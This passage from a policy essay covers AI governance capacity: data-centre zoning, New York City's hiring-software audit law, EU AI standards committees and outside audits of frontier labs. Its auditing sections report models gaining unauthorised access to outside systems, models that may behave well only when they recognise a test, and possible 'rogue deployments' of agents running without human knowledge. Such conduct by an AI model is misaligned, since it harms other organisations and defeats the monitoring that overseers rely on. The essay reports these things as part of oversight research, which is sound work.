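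Local governments can also restrict their own use of NDAs. Big Rapids Township in Michigan prohibits its officials from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayers' money. Pima County lets officials sign, but the agreements expire 90 days before any vote and the county must then disclose the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Pima County's rule fits the companies' arguments better than a complete ban because it allows secrecy while a company looks for land, and it still gives residents three months to read the plans. A small government may also find it easier to resist pressure when it can point to a rule.

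Many more local governments have changed their zoning. FAS tracked 42 local measures on data centres across 24 states: one from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026, including a ballot measure scheduled for November. The count probably exaggerates the increase, because FAS did its research in 2026 and did not try to find every measure, but the search method alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

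Fourteen of the 42 are moratoria, which pause new projects for a few months to a year or more. Officials nearly always say that their zoning code does not mention data centres and that they need time to study noise, water and power before they write new rules. A moratorium is one of the few ways for a small government to narrow a capacity gap without spending much money, because it removes the deadline. It helps only if officials use the time, and it can itself lead to a lawsuit, as it did in Gibraltar.

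Another 23 are zoning ordinances. Many define data centres for the first time, confine them to industrial areas or require a public hearing before approval. Saline Township lacked this kind of preparation. A town that names a place where data centres may go weakens the claim that it has excluded them, and it can still refuse them elsewhere.

A few places have gone further. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, and in July New York's governor ordered a statewide pause on permits. A state has the lawyers to defend such a decision, but a permanent ban by a small Michigan town would invite the same claim that Saline Township faced.

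### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has far more money and staff than any township, but it still struggled to enforce a fairly simple AI law. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software to score or screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

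The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. If the software advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women, the women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so the ratio is 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among 32 companies in which the city department had found only one, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

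Two public bodies had examined the same companies under the same law, so comparing their findings is unusually close to a direct test of whether a more capable overseer would decide differently. The Comptroller found possible violations that no court has confirmed, and auditors looking for mistakes tend to read documents strictly. Even so, the two bodies' findings differ too much to be explained by differences in interpretation alone.

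The department did not necessarily need more staff. According to the audit, it failed to use its own enforcement workbook and did not consult the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise. It also relied on complaints, many of which never reached it. When auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, operators misrouted 75% of them. Better training for hotline staff could fix that without hiring AI experts. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

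The law's larger problem is that hardly any employers publish audits, and better enforcement of this kind would not solve it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, although the law would not cover all of that software.

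The other 373 employers in the students' sample had not necessarily broken the law. Local Law 144 applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that counts the score as 60% of a decision and an interview as 40% needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and weights the two equally does not, as long as the score never overrules the interviewers. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes its decisions. Wright and colleagues therefore call the missing reports "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

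This is a fault in how the law was written. The department has no power to investigate on its own initiative or demand records, so even with twice as many inspectors it would still have to rely on what most employers tell it. Candidates can complain, but they rarely know how much weight a company gave to a score. The city could fix much of this by extending the law to any software that scores candidates, whatever weight the employer gives it, and by requiring employers to file their audits in a public register. The department keeps no such register, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

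The penalties are also too low to make a cautious employer publish its audit results. A company could owe at most $547,500 for a year of a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost much more. This may be one reason the published results look so good. In the reports the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software does meet that standard, but employers with worse results had a strong incentive to keep them private or to decide that the law did not apply to them.

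The drafting may itself reflect a difference in influence. Research on the public comments, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying helped shape the law's definition of hiring software. A department with more technical staff might have recognised the consequences of a narrow definition sooner, but it would still have needed political support to reject one.

New York City can also regulate only the employers, not the specialist companies, many based elsewhere, that most employers rent their hiring software from. An employer or its auditor often has no access to the model or the data behind it. A city that buys software can ask for that access before it pays.

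### Cities as buyers of AI

As a buyer, a city has bargaining power that doesn't depend on any statute. It can make test results, audit rights or advance notice of changes a condition of the contract. Large cities have more of this power because their business is worth more to vendors. A small city may have to accept the vendor's standard terms unless it buys jointly with others.

A city can use this power only when it has a contract to negotiate. In 2024 Nari Johnson and colleagues published interviews with employees of seven American cities, who said AI tools often bypassed the usual procurement process. If a department accepts a free trial, or an existing supplier adds an AI feature to software the city already uses, the city may never get a chance to review the tool or set conditions.

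New York City still has trouble keeping track of its AI tools. In 2023 the State Comptroller found an "incomplete and ad hoc" approach to AI at several agencies, including the police and the education department, and made recommendations. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried them out, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had written guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it had no complete inventory of those tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

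New York City publishes a yearly list of algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 edition was the longest so far. But agencies decide what to report, and the risk assessments are voluntary. A city that doesn't know how many of its departments use the same vendor cannot bargain with that vendor as one large customer. It also cannot tell which of its agencies need an audit under Local Law 144, which applies to the city's own hiring as well as to private employers.

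More staff would help with the assessments, but the gaps in the inventory come mainly from a lack of authority. A central office can compile a full list with only a few people, but whatever its size, it needs the power to make every agency answer its questions. In 2025 the City Council passed laws that require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse the tools agencies use, evaluate their risks and create a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

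## Who can afford to take part in writing AI standards?

In New York City, industry lobbied over the definition of hiring software, but the City Council wrote the law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell AI help write the technical detail of the rules. For example, the Act requires that the remaining risk from a high-risk AI system be "acceptable", but does not define how much risk that is. JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, has to turn such words into steps a company can follow, and almost anyone with enough time and money can take part in its work.

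### How a standard is made

The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21's five working groups draft the standards. A group often starts without a draft and invites contributions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, as saying that companies offer their internal policies at this stage and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". Members speak for themselves and their employers, and try to reach consensus.

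The finished draft then goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country with an interest in the standard may comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. After the group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, hold a formal vote. Each decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

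The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance takes effect only then, and only for the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but it then has to demonstrate its compliance itself.

Suppose a national authority suspects that a recruitment program discriminates against older applicants, but the company has followed every step of a harmonised standard on bias. The authority would have to show that the program breaks the law anyway. Shrishak thinks this situation is quite possible, because a company can "tick all the boxes" and its program may still cause harm. An authority without technical staff would struggle to prove the violation, so the wording of the standard matters most where authorities are least able to enforce the law.

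### The cost of taking part

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national standards bodies charge membership fees. The time required is a bigger barrier. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining her members' feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents, and was dealing with people who had worked on standards for twenty years.

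A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. A small German company may send one person to DIN, while Google can send people to several national bodies and have them make the same argument in each. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and later realising that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to reveal who is paying them, which makes it even harder to tell whom participants represent.

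EU law tries to correct this by funding four organisations to represent interests that standards committees tend to neglect. The European Commission listed their average yearly grants and their roles in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
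| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These sums have to cover all the organisations' work on standards. If an experienced specialist costs €150,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for about two and a half people to work on everything from factory machinery to AI.

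The four organisations can propose text, argue in working groups and even run them, but they have no vote on the final draft. They can have real influence while a group is seeking consensus, but much less if the national bodies later disagree. SBS's convenor post probably gives it more influence than several ordinary seats would, because a convenor judges when a group has reached consensus.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

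There is no public official list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the committee's secretariat for one and got no answer. It then found 143 people on LinkedIn and other websites who said they were members or whose colleagues described them as members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities and think tanks, 13 worked for civil society groups, and 29 fit none of these categories.

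The campaigners could not confirm every membership, and some members never mention the committee online. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the count may have missed at least a quarter. It may also over-represent consultants looking for clients, who have more reason to advertise their membership than civil servants do, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias.

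The Commission accepted at the time that industry was in the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society had more experts on AI than on other safety rules. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". CEN and CENELEC later told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, for example through a website and ETUC's newsletter.

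A newer count seems to contradict the first. The committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and based on the results, the Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many people replied.

The two counts probably treated consultants differently, since the membership is unlikely to have changed much in two months. Grouping the 24 consultants in the first count with industry gives a non-industry share of 45%, while counting them as independents gives 62%. Neither figure is much use without information about the consultants' clients.

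Over half of the 54 corporate members worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, and civil society had the same number. The argument that American technology companies dominate therefore depends on who does the work, rather than on how many members they employ. An official in one national committee said that about twenty people there follow AI standards closely and at most five write them. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its members agreed on.

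National committees look similar. Britain's committee, which still takes part in European standards after Brexit, had 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Civil society therefore has few people in the bodies that vote, and the civil society organisations the EU funds have no vote.

### International and American standards

Much of the source material comes from SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In early 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said attending would mean doubling their resources anyway.

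More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of these international standards, and six worked for companies. A group that joins the discussion only in Europe may therefore find much of the text already written.

Staff at the American agency NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Commenting required no membership or travel, and the guide is free. But commenters still have to pay for expert time, so industry can still send most of the comments, as it did on the EPA's air pollution rules. The framework's wording also matters less, because following it creates no general presumption of compliance with federal law.

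### Has participation changed a standard?

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over quality management, the internal procedures a company must have to keep its AI systems within the law. There was already an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, and a Microsoft employee who had edited it also became the editor of the European project. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard.

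Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the standard's definition could have weighed harm to people against its own profits and opportunities. After more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

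The European committee therefore rejected a text that the international one had accepted. The same expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21. This suggests the wider membership made a difference, but the law did too. JTC 21 was working to an Act that required protection of fundamental rights. The Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that ignored this requirement, so industry would probably have lost there even if it had won the argument inside the committee.

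There is no documented case in which a clause became weaker because a consumer group or trade union could not afford to attend. Such a case would be hard to find because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies involved, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. A researcher would need successive drafts, comments and attendance records to link a weaker clause to a group's absence.

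Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Commission replied that it did not hold a list of members' employers, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't explain why their employees' affiliations should be secret.

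On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

The Commission's review also depends on staff. It has used outside consultants, including Ernst & Young, to assess standards in other fields. Ernst & Young has its own people on JTC 21. For AI, the Commission decided to use its own experts. Seven officials are registered as observers on the committee, and five of them come from the AI Office's regulation and compliance team, which also has to enforce the Act.

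### Why were the standards late?

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, and the rules on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. By February 2026 it had not recognised any standards for the Act. In June the EU's member states gave final approval to an amendment that changed the timetable, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

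The late standards were an important reason for the postponement. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that when rumours of a pause were circulating a year earlier, it emerged that the Commission had considered one only in case of problems with the standards. But postponing the rules was a political choice, since the delay did not legally require it. Companies can comply without a harmonised standard, and the Commission could have prepared its own specifications instead. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance.

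Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work at the international level. The long argument over ISO/IEC 42001 fits that theory, though the standard's supporters may have just wanted one standard for the whole world. But the theory is a poor explanation for the delay as a whole, and something else must have held up the standards that took longer than EN 18286, the European quality management standard that came out of the argument. EN 18286 was apparently the first AI Act standard to get its reference in the Official Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

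The difficulty of the task explains more. Harmonised standards had previously covered matters such as toy flammability, and JTC 21 was the first committee to write them for fundamental rights. It also began before legislators had finished the Act, and the Commission had to amend its request in 2025. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

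The timetable was unrealistic as well. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even with the dispute, EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal less than three and a half years after the Commission's first request. That was fast for a European standard, but the Commission had allowed about two years.

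A shortage of experts probably added to the delay. If only five people in a national committee can write a standard, they can't handle ten subjects at once. More experts from consumer groups and universities could have shared the drafting, but they would also have raised more objections, which a committee that works by consensus has to deal with. Their participation might have improved the standards without getting them finished any sooner.

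JTC 21 responded to the delay with a new calendar that sets strict time limits for resolving comments. In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider reforms to European standard-setting, including clearer deadlines, an average time of four years instead of six, and broader participation by small companies. Shorter deadlines are easiest to meet for companies that can assign several people to a draft. ETUC, with perhaps two or three specialists for all its subjects, would need more money just to keep its present influence.

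### The code of practice

Standards would not be ready in time for the rules on general-purpose AI models, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Independent experts chaired the drafting, but the model developers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants could not attend. Torchio and Goodger, of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, cite Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which found that industry also had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. People in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission also became much less open around the time of the third draft.

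The published drafts make it possible to follow the text in a way that JTC 21's rules do not allow:

| Draft | Main changes that Torchio and Goodger identify |
|---|---|
| First | Lists six systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models |
| Second | Splits the risks into two tiers and moves some, such as those to fundamental rights, into "additional risks for consideration" |
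| Third | Weakens the second tier's title to risks for "potential consideration" and makes concessions on copyright |
| Final, July 2025 | Drops the tiers, whistleblower protections and "adequacy assessments" of developers, but keeps outside evaluation of models |

Some of these changes suited developers. Removing the whistleblower protections made it harder for regulators to learn about problems inside a company, and developers have to submit full safety reports only when they release a model. But industry did not get everything it wanted. Developers of the most advanced models must let outside evaluators examine new models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies. They must also analyse whether other risks, including those to mental health, are systemic.

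Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft by arguing that mostly non-European companies would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were uniquely placed to address. Torchio and Goodger criticise the last few months but conclude that the Commission, for the most part, "skilfully managed" an inclusive process. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so private meetings with them can improve a draft. Publishing the minutes would have let others check whether the meetings had done so.

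Most of the developers' influence may have come from outside the workshops. Signing the code is voluntary, and several companies repeatedly threatened not to sign if it contained strict measures on copyright or risk. The US government also pressed the EU to weaken or abandon the code. An AI Office with ten times as many experts could have answered the companies' technical arguments better, but it would still have needed their signatures.

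## Can outside auditors check companies that control their access?

A few private organisations do most of the outside evaluation that the EU's code of practice calls for, and they can see little more than the public can unless the developer agrees to give them more access.

### Who audits advanced AI?

METR, the best-known auditor, is an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. It relies on donors, whose support helped it hire researchers, engineers and a chief operating officer between March and June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Apollo Research focuses on models that deceive people. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

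Unlike Accenture, the specialist auditors are small compared with the developers. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team inside Anthropic has six members. They have company computers, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Six auditors can ask difficult questions, but they cannot read much of what a developer's models produce. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude itself then reviewed the 9.2 million that the first search had picked out, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If six people each read one of those 9.2 million transcripts every minute, they would need about 14 years of full-time work. Auditors therefore need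 software to choose what to read, and they may have to use the developer's own model.

Audits have no standard contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. Three of the paper's many authors worked for METR and two for Apollo Research, which gave them an interest in promoting audits but also put them in a good position to know how companies arrange them.

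METR publishes some of the terms of its agreements with AI companies. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic let METR run the model for ten working days and see the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### How much assurance do these audits give?

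*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which show how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. The paper, published in January 2026, called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and considers risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its employees use.

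At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. *Frontier AI Auditing* says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and calls for research and trials to make them possible.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows one reason outside audits are so difficult. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, believing they were all the relevant ones, and later discovered that it had missed a set. If a company can lose track of its own records by honest mistake, an outside auditor can hardly prove it has seen all of them without some independent way to know what records exist.

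Auditing has probably moved beyond AAL-1 since January, at least at Anthropic. A team with employee-like access can study how the company trains and monitors its models, which a tester who has ten days with one model cannot do. But the team still works with systems and records that Anthropic controls.

### How can a developer shape an audit?

The developer usually chooses the auditor. Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably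 have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

According to Kwak, officials come to share an industry's outlook under these conditions. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, which is some evidence that it has not come to share the industry's outlook. The public cannot see which questions METR decided not to ask, or which other auditors Anthropic considered and rejected.

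Timing also depends largely on the developer. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, half of what the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Other audits finish long after the decisions they concern. On 5 November METR published a judgement about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic caused the delay, but a warning in that review would have come too late to affect how the company used those models over the summer.

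The developer can limit the scope and depth of an audit as well. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received little other information from Anthropic. In September it received much more information about Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, but it ran only a few tests of its own, so it relied more on what Anthropic told it.

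The last stage a company can control is publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In that case, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

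| METR's publication | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, 1 September | Ten working days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could edit it, subject to METR's final approval |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration study, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

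In these cases, deeper access led to more redactions. The November study rests on better evidence than the October review, but readers can check less of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might make the whole industry less safe. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

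METR's terms partly protect readers. METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. For further protection, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

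In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that outside scientists could then judge whether an auditor had done a good job, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly auditors. METR's August report on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did well by this standard. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can, although METR kept its prompts and code private. The November study falls well short of the same standard.

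### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, the company raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The risk is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

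METR's October review covered the part of the report about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access.

Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The models' abilities are growing quickly, which makes this agreement much less reassuring. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

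Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some reasons for that doubt in its limitations section. Models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes, and some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. The report's argument also relies partly on experience with earlier models, which is weaker evidence about a more capable one. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce good results even if it were unsafe.

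The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the overly optimistic impression left by the public report, but the public can't see the examples and has to trust METR's judgment.

METR had much better access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the automation of AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE described that threshold as twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up. In August, Anthropic had said its models were still below the threshold, though with reduced confidence.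 METR admits that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, so its disagreement with Anthropic over this difficult judgement doesn't show that Anthropic misreported anything.

### Would a larger auditor have found more?

Access was METR's main limit in both cases. With ten times the staff, it would still have had the same internal report to read in October and the same duty to accept redactions in November.

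The test of Mythos 5 in June is a better example of a capacity gap. METR couldn't establish the upper limit of the model's abilities because the model did too well on the available tasks. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone. More engineers could have built those tasks, but they would have had to keep adding new ones, since each new model may do too well on the previous set.

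Some questions would be difficult even with unlimited staff and access. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that developers' claims about the danger are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. AI auditors often have to invent their tests as well as run them, because they lack the kind of long-developed rules that accountants use to check a company's profits. Cotra would therefore rather auditors investigate open questions than certify what companies say.

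### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, particularly about the role of contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI models easy to monitor, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

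OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not publicly describe what they had done.

Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported more details, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for such conversations but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

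Both accounts could be partly true. A company can invite an auditor in and still expect its employees to follow rules about what they share and how. Disappearing messages make it hard to check later whether employees followed those rules. But the reported messages were with Greenblatt, so they don't explain what was wrong with Korbak's communication with METR.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about them had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. More auditors would not fix this, but a written rule on what employees may tell an auditor, and through which channels, would help honest staff and make a real violation easier to prove.

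### Legal risks and safe harbours

A small auditor also has to worry about lawsuits. Researchers without a contract have to test the public version of a model, and trying to make it do something dangerous can violate the terms of service. The developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue. An auditor with a contract has permission to test, but it usually agrees to confidentiality and could be sued for publishing something the developer considered secret. If the auditor approved a model that later caused harm, the victims might sue it too.

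Suppose a non-profit auditor is 90% sure of a damaging finding and expects a lawsuit to cost it $1 million if the finding is wrong. Publishing then has an expected cost of $100,000, and an unpaid auditor earns nothing if the finding is right. A large developer could easily bear that cost, but a non-profit might soften the finding or leave it out. It is hard to know how often this happens, because auditors rarely disclose what they chose not to publish.

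The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers and developers create one for good-faith safety research and auditing, but only for auditors that follow established best practices. This condition is meant to avoid a gap in liability, because complete immunity would also protect careless auditors and might leave the people they harmed without compensation.

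A developer could quickly create a limited safe harbour by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, though it could later withdraw the promise. A statute would last longer and could also cover claims by third parties. Either would help independent researchers more than METR, which already has permission to test, but neither would give anyone the right to see a company's internal records. An auditor protected from lawsuits can also still lose its access.

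### What have outside audits achieved?

Audits have already corrected mistakes. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions in Anthropic's survey of how its employees used the model. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

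Preparing for an audit can lead a company to find problems itself. Anthropic was assembling records that METR had requested when it discovered the transcripts missing from its July search. When it scanned them, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

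An auditor that works with several developers can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and explained how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Competitors are unlikely to show one another this kind of information, and none of the four could have produced the comparison alone.

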